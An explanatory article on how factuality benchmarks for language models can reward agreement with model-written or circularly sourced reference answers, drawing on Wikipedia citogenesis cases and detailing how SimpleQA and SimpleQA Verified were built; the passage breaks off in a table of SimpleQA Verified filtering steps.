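# Circular reporting and factuality benchmarks: when reference answers come from earlier models

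## What factuality benchmarks are and how their answers can become circular

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions or prompts that researchers use to measure how often a language model's factual statements are correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently whether or not the content is true, so developers publish benchmark scores as evidence of reliability. Every score depends on what the benchmark's builders treat as true, which may be a reference answer written in advance or a reference source, such as an encyclopedia article or a web page. A grader, usually another model, compares the tested model's output with this reference.

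Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) state in *HalluLens* that factuality requires an oracle (an authority that settles the answer) "external to the model or even the AI system". Benchmark builders could meet this condition without much thought when people wrote nearly all encyclopedias, newspapers and web pages. Those sources now contain text that language models wrote. If a reference answer comes from an earlier model's output, a later model can be marked correct for agreeing with it, even if that answer is false.

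### Four ways to decide what is true

The simplest benchmarks store a short answer with each question. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 such questions, selected from OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA and cleaned up. One asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and the stored answer is June 24, 1896. The grader is given the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. It doesn't check when Racim was actually born, so if the stored date were wrong, a reply that matched it would still be marked correct. A grading prompt in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) makes this explicit: "Judge only consistency with the reference".

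Short reference answers don't work for grading a long report, so some builders check its statements against a fixed corpus, often Wikipedia. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had research agents (systems that search the web and write up what they find) produce articles on 100 subjects. A model then extracted the facts from Wikipedia's article on each subject and checked whether the agent's article included them. The team also counted contradictions. One system built on GPT-4.1 contradicted Wikipedia in 24.69% of its statements but its own cited pages in only 2.94%, though it cited little, which left less for it to contradict. The team suspects that the system picked up wrong information from its sources. That is plausible, but the count can't show whether the system or Wikipedia was wrong in any given case, because a fixed-corpus benchmark always treats its corpus as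 correct.

Live-search grading judges a statement against what a web search returns at the time of grading. *NewsBench* (2026) describes a method in which one model extracts the checkable claims from an answer and a judge model, which may consult the internet, labels each claim supported or unsupported. Live-search grading is different from letting the *tested* model search. In FACTS Search, part of a Google benchmark suite presented in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the tested models use a search engine but the grader works from stored answers.

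Finally, a benchmark can supply a document and test whether the model's response sticks to it, as FACTS Grounding does in the same suite. The score measures faithfulness to the document, not truth. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model fails if it answers "Paris" when asked where the Games took place according to the document. Since nobody claims that the document is true, it hardly matters who or what wrote it, though authorship matters a good deal for the other three designs.

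### Circular reporting and citogenesis

Circular reporting occurs when a piece of information appears to come from several independent sources but all of them got it from the same one. Sources are independent if they reached a claim separately, so that an error in one does not cause the same error in another. Two people who each saw a car crash are independent witnesses. If only one of them saw it and told the other, an investigator who interviews both still has only one independent account.

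Wikipedia has its own variety. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named it in a November 2011 comic, xkcd's *Citogenesis*, with a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. Munroe's example is the invented claim that Steven Chu, then US energy secretary, had designed the scroll lock key in a college project. It gains its citation in four steps:

1. A user makes up a fact and types it into Wikipedia without a source.
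2. A rushed writer looks the subject up on Wikipedia and repeats the claim in a published article.
3. Surprised readers check Wikipedia and flag the claim for review. An editor finds the published article and adds it as a citation.
4. Other writers, who now have a real source, repeat the claim, and the references multiply.

The editor in step 3 looked for a source and found one, which is roughly what a conscientious editor should do. The error is visible only to someone who compares dates and notices that the claim was in Wikipedia before the article that now supports it was published. Real claims had gone through all four steps, some by way of national newspapers, before anyone had a chatbot. A language model can now take the place of the user who makes up the fact, the rushed writer, or both. A benchmark builder who later looks up the subject finds a claim with a respectable citation and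 stores it as a reference answer.

### Three routes for model output into the score

A contaminated reference is a reference source or answer that comes wholly or partly from a language model's output. The output can enter through the source, or through a model that helps write or check the answers. Even when the reference is clean, model output can affect the score through the grader.

Suppose a benchmark asks what year the fictional lighthouse at Marrow Point changed from oil to electric light. The primary source, meaning the record made closest to the fact, is the keeper's log, where the year is recorded as 1934. Some time ago, a chatbot produced a short history of the lighthouse with the year as 1928.

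The reference source is the first place a chatbot's error can enter. A tourism site publishes the chatbot's history, and a Wikipedia editor cites the site. The benchmark builder, who is careful and uses no AI tools, copies 1928 from Wikipedia. A new model that learned 1928 from the same pages then gains a point, and a model that learned 1934 from a scan of the log loses one.

Real benchmarks rely heavily on Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues require a supporting Wikipedia page for every answer in FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. This is sensible because the test is meant to measure recall of things a model has seen, and developers probably all train on Wikipedia. Estimates so far of how much of Wikipedia is model-written are low. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that over 5% of newly created articles contained passages that AI had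 probably generated, and *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the influence of models at about 1% in certain categories.

An average may understate the risk for benchmarks, though, because builders look for obscure subjects to avoid easy questions. An obscure subject may have only a handful of pages, so one bad page counts for more. Tom's Hardware reported that ChatGPT was drawing on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, for such queries. A simulation described in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) gives some evidence of what happens once answers return as sources. The firm Graphite turned models' answers into web articles and gave these to the models as references in later rounds, and the spread of answers began to shift. Graphite's questions included matters of taste, such as the best restaurant in San Francisco, where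 answers can drift more easily than answers about dates.

Now suppose that Wikipedia's article on the lighthouse correctly states that the harbour board voted for electric light in 1928 and that the new lamp came on in 1934. The builder asks a model with a search tool to draft the reference answer. The model returns 1928 with a link to the article, and a human checker opens the link, sees "1928" beside "electric light" and approves the answer. The reference answer now contains the model's error, even though no page is wrong.

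FACTS Parametric began with a step like this one, followed by stronger checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, drafted a candidate answer to each question, and Cheng and colleagues kept the questions for which a Wikipedia page supported the draft. To make the set hard, they then discarded every question for which any of five other models agreed with Gemini's draft. A question could therefore survive either because it was difficult or because Gemini was wrong. Catching Gemini's errors depended largely on the three human annotators who checked each surviving question and answer, under instructions to look beyond the linked page. These annotators saw the candidate answer before they judged it, whereas in the original SimpleQA a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer.

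Other builders use models for more of the work, or for different tasks. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to develop, filter and revise 6,000 questions from authoritative publications, which people then reviewed and validated. Haas and colleagues used models with search to find questions on which sources conflict, and then corrected or removed them. A helper model can remove human errors from a benchmark and also introduce its own, so we can't tell just from its use whether the answers got better or worse.

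The remaining risk is that the grader relies on what it learned in training. Say the stored answer is 1934, copied by hand from the keeper's log. A grader that sees this answer is unlikely to make a mistake, because it only has to check whether the response also gives 1934. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) read 300 graded SimpleQA responses for *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and disagreed with the grader on two. Without a stored answer, the risk is much larger. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* also contains a prompt that tells the grader to rate an answer's truthfulness without a reference, and a grader whose training data gave the date as 1928 may well mark 1934 as false. Some designs fall in between. For the image questions in FACTS Multimodal, people wrote the list of facts that a good answer should contain, but the grader also penalises contradictions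 of "common knowledge", which it has to judge from its own knowledge.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues more broadly that a model's judgment of model output is inherently circular, and that neither a better model nor better calibration can fix this. This is a serious objection to a grader with no outside evidence, but it seems overstated for a grader that compares two dates, one of them from a logbook.

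### Test-set leakage and model collapse

Test-set leakage occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers reach a model through its training data or search results. Even if the leaked answer is true, the score is misleading because the model has already seen the test. Bang and colleagues report this problem for TruthfulQA, an older benchmark that has ended up in training data. The usual remedy is to use new questions, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that they reduce leakage substantially but don't eliminate it. New questions don't fix contaminated references and may make them more likely. For example, Wang and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles created between March and December 2025 so that the material would postdate the models' training, but by then editors could have used chatbots to write those articles.

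Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on model output. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained nine successive generations of a model, each on text from the one before, and the last generation produced nonsense. A benchmark with sound references would detect this degradation, whereas a contaminated reference makes the measurement wrong and can leave the model unchanged. The two problems may make each other worse. Vu et al. (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*, found that training models on each other's outputs can expose them to concepts they had missed but can also make their performance on shared tasks more alike, and similar models are probably more prone to the same mistakes.

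### Model-written, false and not independent

People often confuse three separate properties of a text: whether a model wrote it, whether it is true, and whether it is independent of other sources. In the lighthouse example, a chatbot's accurate summary of the keeper's log is model-written and true. A 1950s guidebook with a misprint gives the wrong date, though no model was involved. Two newspapers that reprint the harbour board's announcement are not independent of each other, yet both may have the year right. A perfect detector of model-written text would therefore reject the accurate summary and keep the misprint. It would provide useful information about where a page came from, but it could not confirm the date.

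Independence is the hardest of the three to see because it is a relation between the reference answer and the model under test, which can't be judged from a page alone. A question set built from Wikipedia is not independent of a model trained on Wikipedia, even if people wrote every word of it, because both will tend to be wrong where Wikipedia is wrong. Model-written text adds another way for this to happen. If 1928 was the kind of guess that language models tend to make about lighthouses, a new model might give 1928 without having read the tourism site. The result is a shared error, the same false answer from two sources or models with no copying between them.

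### Truth or agreement

When a benchmark's reference answers are correct, agreeing with the earlier models that supplied them is the same as being correct. But when a reference answer is wrong, the benchmark rewards a model for repeating the error and penalizes it for answering correctly. The final percentage doesn't show how many such items there were.

Agreement among models is tempting evidence that few reference answers are wrong, and *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) openly relies on it. GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and no human verified them. ERI reports that three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, all scored at least 4 out of 5 on 68.8% of the items, and that leading models scored 3 or below on only 1.7%. The argument is that if a reference answer had been wrong, at least one of the three would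 have diverged from it and lost marks.

This reasoning works if the models make their mistakes independently. If they share a mistake with GPT-5 Mini, they agree with the wrong answer and the item passes the check. ERI also claims that the models which wrote, answered and graded the questions share no training pipeline. But each role included an OpenAI model. GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions, GPT-5 was one of the models that answered them, and GPT-4.1 Mini was one of the three graders.

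Huang and colleagues directly tested how scores change when model output replaces human references, although they did so for translation. They took a test built from Wikipedia sentences and replaced the human translations with ones by GPT-4o-mini. On French, the BLEU score of Facebook's NLLB system rose from 87.04 to 96.75, overtaking a Helsinki-NLP system whose score rose from 88.39 to 89.40. BLEU counts overlapping wording, so a system can gain just by phrasing things the way GPT-4o-mini does. When the answer is a year, similar phrasing isn't enough. A model gains from a wrong reference answer only if it gives the same wrong year, so the size of the problem depends on how often models do that.

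## Documented cases of invented facts that gained citations

Wikipedia stores every past version of each article with the time of the edit, so it is the easiest place to trace how an invented fact gained a citation. Four well-known cases began before ChatGPT existed, so people made all the mistakes in them.

| Claim | First appearance on Wikipedia | Repetition elsewhere | Return as a citation | Correction |
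|---|---|---|---|---|
| People call the coati the "Brazilian aardvark" | July 2008 | National newspapers, June 2010 | A newspaper article, date unclear | May 2014 |
| Casio introduced the F-91W watch in 1991 | March 2009 | BBC, 2011 | The BBC article, after 2011 | June 2019 |
| A group of rabbits is a "fluffle" | 30 July 2007 | A source dated 2011 | 2015 | Origin traced in June 2023, but the word is now in use |
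| Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster | 6 February 2012 | Bodies funded by the Scottish Government, by 2014 | Articles in the *Scotsman* and the *Mirror*, dates unclear | July 2022 |

### The Brazilian aardvark

Dylan Breves and his brother saw coatis, American relatives of the raccoon, on a trip to the Iguaçu Falls and mistook them for aardvarks. In July 2008, Breves, then 17, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. The edit was a private joke, and he gave no source. The phrase does not appear online before then. About a year later, he searched for it and found it on hundreds of websites.

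On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Because the stories appeared on the same day and at least three of them placed the animals in Cumbria, the reporters probably worked from one announcement. The nickname may therefore have been copied from Wikipedia only once, even though four newspapers appeared to confirm it.

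The name then appeared in books from university presses. One from Cambridge used it in a passage about the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, who complained that nearly every naturalist after Marcgrave had copied Marcgrave's mistake about the animal's toes.

By then Wikipedia's article cited a newspaper story for the name. An editor who doubted the name had little evidence to cite against it, because reference books don't list false names for animals. Editors removed the name in May 2014, after Eric Randall wrote about it in the *New Yorker*.

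### The Casio F-91W

The Casio error lasted longer than the aardvark one. In March 2009 someone wrongly entered 1991 on Wikipedia as the year Casio introduced the F-91W, a cheap digital watch. The BBC gave the same year in a 2011 article, and Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents names the *Guardian* and Bloomberg among the other outlets that repeated it. The BBC's writer seems to have taken the year from Wikipedia, but this is a suspicion based on dates.

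The correct year for the F-91W is 1989, which Casio now gives on its website in *F-91W watches*. People who contacted primary sources repeatedly got the same answer. These answers didn't settle the matter, because Wikipedia's editors prefer published secondary sources, which any reader can look up, to a reply that one person has received. The editors normally trust the BBC, so its article outweighed the replies from primary sources.

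Editors did not change the year until June 2019, when Phillip Moyer of KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, published an article about the error that they could cite. The correction, like the mistake, came through a news report, although the evidence for 1989 had been available for years.

Builders choose this kind of fact for short-answer benchmarks because it has a single, numeric answer. If a builder in 2015 had asked for the watch's release year and required two sources, Wikipedia and the BBC would have met the requirement, and a model that answered 1989 would have lost the point.

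### Fluffle

In June 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced "fluffle" to a Wikipedia edit of 30 July 2007. A user called Freeridr had added to the article on rabbits the unsourced claim that people in parts of northern Canada often use the word for a group of rabbits or hares. In *fluffle*, a reply to Zimmer on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Chris (2023) objected that northern Canada has hares but no wild rabbits. Nobody has established who made the word up. A Way with Words' *Who Coined the Word "Fluffle" to Refer to a Group of Rabbits?* tells of a listener whose friend claimed to have coined it with others at the University of Alberta and put it into Wikipedia for fun. The dates are compatible with that claim, but little else supports it.

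The claim first appeared in the article in 2007, and editors removed it in 2010. It was restored in 2015 with a source from 2011. An editor who compares only the 2015 edit with its source sees that the source is four years older, so the citation looks sound. Only the article's full history shows that the claim appeared four years before the source. Comparing dates works if the comparison starts from the claim's first appearance, which is easy to miss when the claim has been removed and restored.

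The other difficulty is that the claim has partly come true. Wiktionary lists *fluffle* as an informal noun for a group of rabbits, with quotations from books published in 2017 and 2021, and gives the Wikipedia edit as its etymology. Chris called it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A benchmark can reasonably accept "fluffle" today as an informal word for a group of rabbits, but there is no good evidence that people in northern Canada called such a group that in 2007. A search for either question would bring up the same pages.

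Names are especially prone to this because people can make an invented name real by using it, which isn't true of a false date, such as 1991 for a watch launched in 1989. In June 2012 a Wikipedia editor gave the baseball player Mike Trout the nickname "Millville Meteor". The media began using it, and Trout later signed autographs with it. The Pringles mascot got the name Julius from a Wikipedia prank in 2006, and the brand's official marketing later adopted it.

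### The inventor of the toaster

The MacMasters hoax began in a lecture at the University of Surrey, when the lecturer warned students about Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had credited herself with inventing the toaster. A student found the false name, "Maddy Kennedy", still in the article and replaced it with his friend's, Alan MacMasters. In February 2013 the student wrote a full biography of MacMasters, with a photograph of himself edited to look Victorian. Other editors helped embellish it.

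Sources disagree on the date of the first edit. *15-Year-Old Uncovers Major Wikipedia Toaster Hoax That Fooled The Media For Years* (Felton, 2022) quotes the hoaxer as placing the lecture on 6 February 2011, while other accounts give 6 February 2012. That date fell on a Sunday in 2011 and a Monday in 2012, so the hoaxer probably misremembered the year.

The *Scotsman* featured the toaster as its Scottish fact of the week, and the *Mirror* listed it among everyday British innovations. Wikipedia's article then cited both, and Felton reports that the citations were completely circular. MacMasters was also on the Bank of England's list of 989 eligible names for the £50 note.

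The references helped protect the story, because a reader who checked them would have found real newspaper articles that supported it. In July 2022, a 15-year-old named Adam thought the photograph looked edited and posted about it online. He did not suspect the rest of the story, but members of Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, then discovered that there was no such inventor. The hoaxer said afterwards that plenty of people had known all along.

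### When authors, databases and books repeat the error

Experts can repeat invented facts too. In 2009 a Wikipedia editor added that Amelia Bedelia, the literal-minded maid of the American children's books, was based on a maid in Cameroon. Herman Parish, who now writes the series, repeated the claim. Most benchmark builders would accept a series' author as an authority on its heroine's origin. Editors removed the claim in July 2014, when the person who invented it published a confession.

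In February 2009, the journalist Andreas Kopietz invented the nickname "Stalin's bathroom" for Karl-Marx-Allee, a tiled boulevard in Berlin, and added it anonymously to German Wikipedia. When he later tried to remove it, other editors put it back because it had citations by then. He had to explain himself in print.

Books and databases can also copy text from Wikipedia and then be cited there as sources. In May 2013 an editor deleted a long-unsourced sentence about the shrub *Elaeagnus multiflora*. It was immediately restored with a citation to a 2008 illustrated encyclopedia of trees and shrubs that had been compiled from Wikipedia articles. In a more serious case, the physician James Heilman discovered in 2019 that DrugBank, an online database of medicines, had copied a large amount of content from Wikipedia's articles on drugs, many of which cited DrugBank. A benchmark builder who checks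 a fact about a drug in both places could therefore be relying on a single source.

Some errors survive despite excellent evidence against them. From 2008, Wikipedia's article on Arthur Meighen, a former Canadian prime minister, stated that he had studied at Osgoode Hall Law School. In 2021 someone added a 2012 newspaper article as the source. Roger Graham's three-volume biography makes clear that Meighen never went to law school. I suspect that few people checking one line of an encyclopedia will consult the biography when they can find and read a newspaper article online in a minute.

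### How common such cases are

Somebody eventually caught each of these errors. Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents had 43 entries in a 2022 version, which is tiny for an encyclopedia with millions of articles. But the list can't be used to estimate the total, because it leaves out cases nobody has detected. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* concludes that the true number is practically impossible to know.

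Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoax articles, meaning whole articles about things that don't exist. They measured how long each survived, how many people viewed it and how often other web pages referred to it. Most hoaxes disappeared quickly and did little harm, but a few lasted a long time and spread widely. This fits volunteers' daily experience that most vandalism is obvious. The findings are less informative about a wrong year in a good article, which is much harder to notice than an invented person.

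### A garbled term that models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist, is the best-known case involving language models, although no model invented the phrase. It goes back to a 1959 paper in *Bacteriological Reviews*, printed in two columns. Digitisation software later joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase appeared again in papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019, probably for an unrelated reason. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a very common method.

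Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology then tested whether language models had picked up the phrase. They gave models passages from the papers, cut off before the phrase, and checked how each one continued. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, and the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The team thought the phrase had most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used in training.

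It is fairly well documented that the phrase passed from papers into models, but the evidence that it passed from models back into papers is weaker. More papers containing the phrase appeared after chatbots became popular, and some of their authors had plausibly used one, but a badly translated sentence would look the same. A meaningless term can survive review if it sounds technical enough. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase as a way of describing electron microscopy of vegetative structures, and later issued a correction.

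### References to papers that do not exist

Language models also make up scientific references with plausible titles and authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 146,932 made-up references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. The collections are the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

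The team started with 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of them. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to help set aside references to non-academic sources, such as websites, and clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar reduced the unmatched share further.

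An unmatched reference may be real but have a garbled title or come from an obscure journal, and some references failed to match long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 10 references in 1,000 used to fail and 13 fail now, the estimate is three invented references per 1,000, though the method doesn't identify which three. The share of unmatched references was fairly flat until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

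The total is safer to state as "well over 100,000" than as an exact six-digit figure, because the data ended in August 2025 and the team assumed that the trends continued to December. The estimates for August alone add up to 12,738, of which 8,140 come from PubMed Central, where the team examined a random tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up. The timing fits chatbots as the cause, and fields whose abstracts show more signs of model use also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), though something else could in principle have raised the number.

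Zhao and colleagues' estimate of invented references could easily be too low. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar had a clear match, or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title. An invented paper that several authors have already copied can pass that test, so the method could miss the invented references that have spread most widely, which matter most for circular reporting.

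Review removed few of the invented references. The team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past the moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. It also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. A benchmark builder can't avoid the problem by excluding a few terrible papers, because most of the increase came from papers in which a small part of the reference list was unmatched. Outside the very best and very worst journals, a journal's standing made no consistent difference.

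Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for publications that don't exist. Someone who looks up a doubtful reference may therefore find a record that came from the false citations themselves, and conclude that the work is real. A grader that runs a search to check whether a cited paper exists could make the same mistake.

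Invented references probably do little direct damage to most factuality benchmarks, which test dates, names and places that a false citation doesn't change. But an invented reference is a reason to doubt the text around it, because the author can't have read the paper and the sentence citing it has no support from that source.

### Real citations that do not support the text

Readers can quickly check whether a cited title exists, but it takes much longer to find out that a real book doesn't contain the claim attributed to it. Zhao and colleagues regard false attributions to real books as more common than invented titles. Two episodes on Wikipedia support their view.

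Wiki Education, a non-profit that supports students and academics who write for Wikipedia, ran an AI detector over 3,078 new articles from its programmes and it flagged 178. Staff compared flagged articles with their sources and found that most of the references were real. However, the sources often didn't contain the information attributed to them, so a check for dead links or missing titles would not have caught the problem.

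A detector can be wrong about individual articles, and people also cite sources they haven't read properly, so we can't tell from this result how much worse the models made the problem. It is still a problem for benchmark builders, because several of the benchmarks described earlier require a supporting page for each answer, and a page can look well supported when it isn't. Anyone checking such an answer has to read the passage that the Wikipedia article cites.

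The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models, introduced the same fault. Editors who checked the translations found claims that the cited sources didn't support, and sources that differed from those in the original articles. English Wikipedia's editors responded by restricting OKA's translators, who can lose their editing rights after repeated warnings.

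A benchmark builder might also use the French article to confirm the English one without knowing that one is a translation of the other. Their agreement would then add no evidence, though any differences would show where the translation changed something.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia's articles are known to be written by a model, Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, launched the site in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Some of the articles closely follow Wikipedia's, and others are new.

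Tom's Hardware reported that ChatGPT uses Grokipedia as a source on obscure subjects. Claims can therefore pass from one company's model to another's through a page that looks like an encyclopedia article, in principle without any human involvement. A reader who sees a citation to Grokipedia may not recognise the name or know how the site works.

The citations show that ChatGPT retrieved the pages, but not that the pages were wrong or that they changed its answers. Some Grokipedia articles are also partly copied from text that people wrote for Wikipedia, so they are a poor second source for anything already in Wikipedia.

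Grokipedia paused its updates in April 2026. The pause prevents new errors but also prevents corrections, and the existing pages can stay in search results and training data. On Wikipedia, editors can still correct old errors.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia had rules against circular sourcing long before chatbots. Editors may not cite Wikipedia, or websites that copy it, in articles. This would have excluded the illustrated encyclopedia of shrubs, but it helps much less with newspapers, because journalists rarely mention that they took a detail from Wikipedia.

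In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion if it was plainly a language model's output that no person had reviewed. Signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, the editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model for basic copyediting suggestions on their own writing, and they may use one for a first translation if they know both languages well enough to check it. Other language editions set their own rules.

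These measures probably keep out a lot of careless text. They work best against editors who paste in a chatbot's answer without reading it, because those editors leave the obvious signs. Editors who tidy up the answer first are hard to catch, and the exception for translation still allows the practice that caused trouble with OKA, although with more checking.

The larger gap is outside Wikipedia, whose rules can't control how newspapers, publishers or museums write. If a reporter takes a wrong date from a chatbot and a respected newspaper prints it, an editor can still cite the article without breaking the prohibition, which covers only what editors write.

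### The missing link to a benchmark

Several of these cases include one or two parts of the path from a model's output, through a reference source, to the stored answer of a factuality benchmark, but none includes the whole path.

| Case | Did model output enter a source? | Did another source or model repeat it? | Did it become a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative electron microscopy | Probably, in later papers; the term itself is older than the models | Yes, several models reproduced the term | No known case |
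| Non-existent references | Yes, as a statistical estimate | Yes, in Google Scholar entries | No known case |
| Articles flagged by Wiki Education | Probably, according to a detector | Not known | No known case |
| OKA translations | Yes | Not known | No known case |
| Grokipedia | Yes, by design | Yes, in ChatGPT's answers | No known case |

The human cases make the last step plausible. The wrong year for a Casio watch, 1991, lasted a decade in the sources that benchmark builders use, and it could have spread the same way if a model had written it first. But these cases don't show that step happening, and we can't tell from them how many reference answers contain a model's error, or whether any do.

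Such a case would also be harder to uncover than the old hoaxes, because a person who copies a wrong date from a chatbot usually believes it. Breves and the creator of Alan MacMasters knew they had made something up and could say so when asked.

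## Tracing where a benchmark's answers come from

A reader can directly inspect the last step of the path, from a source into a reference answer. Builders describe it in the paper that introduces a benchmark, and some also release a link for each answer. Six things are worth writing down:

1. Which sources the answers came from. Look in the released data as well as the paper, because the links can reveal things that the description leaves out.
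2. Which dates apply. There can be three: the date by which the facts had to be known, the date when the builders read the pages, and the date when someone wrote those pages.
3. How many sources support each answer, and whether one could have copied another.
4. Who checked the answers, where they looked, and whether they had already seen the proposed answer.
5. What language models did at each step, including minor jobs such as fixing grammar or deciding whether two answers match.
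6. Which questions the builders threw out, and why. A filter for difficulty or balance can leave wrong answers in place.

Missing information is worth noting too. If a paper doesn't mention any check of the answers, a reader shouldn't assume that there was one.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a good benchmark to practise on because Wei and colleagues describe its construction in unusual detail. OpenAI released it in late 2024, when the best model they tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. Newer models have long passed that score, but builders of other benchmarks still copy SimpleQA's rules.

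Human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the 4,326 questions and supplied a link to a page supporting each answer. Nearly a third of the answers are dates. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 questions, or about four in five. The next most common sources were Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans (410 questions), British university sites (154) and the film database IMDb (121).

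Every question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that models trained on data up to that date could compete fairly. The rule did not restrict when source pages were published, so a trainer working in 2024 could have taken a 1950s football result from a page published that week. Even pages published before the deadline could contain model-written text, because the deadline fell more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

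Model answers affected which questions were kept from the start. After writing a question, each trainer read answers to it from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if they judged all four correct. A trainer who had copied a wrong year from a web page would mark a model's correct year as wrong and keep the question because it seemed hard enough.

ChatGPT then looked for faults, such as questions with several possible answers, and lightly edited the grammar. An edit can change what a question means, but a second trainer limited this risk by answering the edited question without seeing the first trainer's answer. ChatGPT also decided whether the two answers matched, and OpenAI dropped the question if they didn't. No model supplied a reference answer in the described process, though a trainer could have consulted a chatbot without telling anyone.

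### Why two domains are not two independent sources

The two trainers found two to four sources for each question, and Wei and colleagues kept only questions whose sources came from at least two website domains. This removes claims that appear on only one site, which helps protect against one person's typo or private theory.

Pages on different domains can share a source. Wikipedia and the BBC would have counted as two sources for the Casio watch, although the BBC's writer seems to have taken the year from Wikipedia. Counting domains doesn't establish that two pages are independent, so someone has to check where each page's claim came from.

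The rule can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose that the only page with the correct year for the Marrow Point lighthouse, 1934, is a scan of the keeper's log on an archive's website, while the tourism site and Wikipedia both give 1928. The rule would accept a question with 1928 as its answer, because two domains give that year, and reject one with 1934, which appears on only one domain. This can easily happen to facts from primary sources, since few people copy them to other sites.

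An answer with two links on file may not have two pages that support it. Haas and colleagues reviewed the data a year later and found invalid or irrelevant links, including one to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. Some of the invalid links may have worked in 2024.

### What the third trainer could find

After the set was finished, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly selected questions. The ChatGPT grader marked 56 of these answers as different from the stored ones, and Wei and colleagues read all 56:

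| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader wrongly rejected a matching answer | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
| The question or stored answer had a real fault | 28 |

The real faults make up 2.8% of the sample, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* gives the benchmark's error rate as about 3%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be roughly 2% to 4% from sampling error alone. The estimate also assumes that the grader never accepted a different answer as a match.

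Ambiguity was a common fault. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether it meant driving or flying distance. In others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was displayed at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

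The third trainer's work revealed this sort of fault because it can lead two careful people to different answers. The same check would have missed an error that every source had copied. The third trainer searched the same web as the other two, so if every page about a subject gave the same wrong year, all three would have given that year and the question would have counted as sound.

If 30 of the 1,000 questions have faults on which the sources differ, and another 20 have wrong answers that all the sources repeat, the third trainer disagrees only on the 30. The estimated error rate is then 3%, although the true rate is 5%. With 200 copied errors instead of 20, the true rate would be 23% and the estimate would still be 3%. Nothing suggests that SimpleQA has anywhere near that many. The 3% is a sensible estimate of ambiguity, conflict and carelessness, but it contains no information about copied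 errors.

### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. They did the work themselves instead of hiring raters, and they report how many questions remained after each step.

| Step | Questions left | What it removes | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | | |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | Heavy reliance on one page | Many pages from one site |
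| Drop questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | Clusters, such as 119 questions on when Colombian municipalities were founded | A wrong answer to the question kept from a cluster |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 2,664 | Series, such as eight questions on Indian transport office codes | A wrong answer to the question kept from a series |
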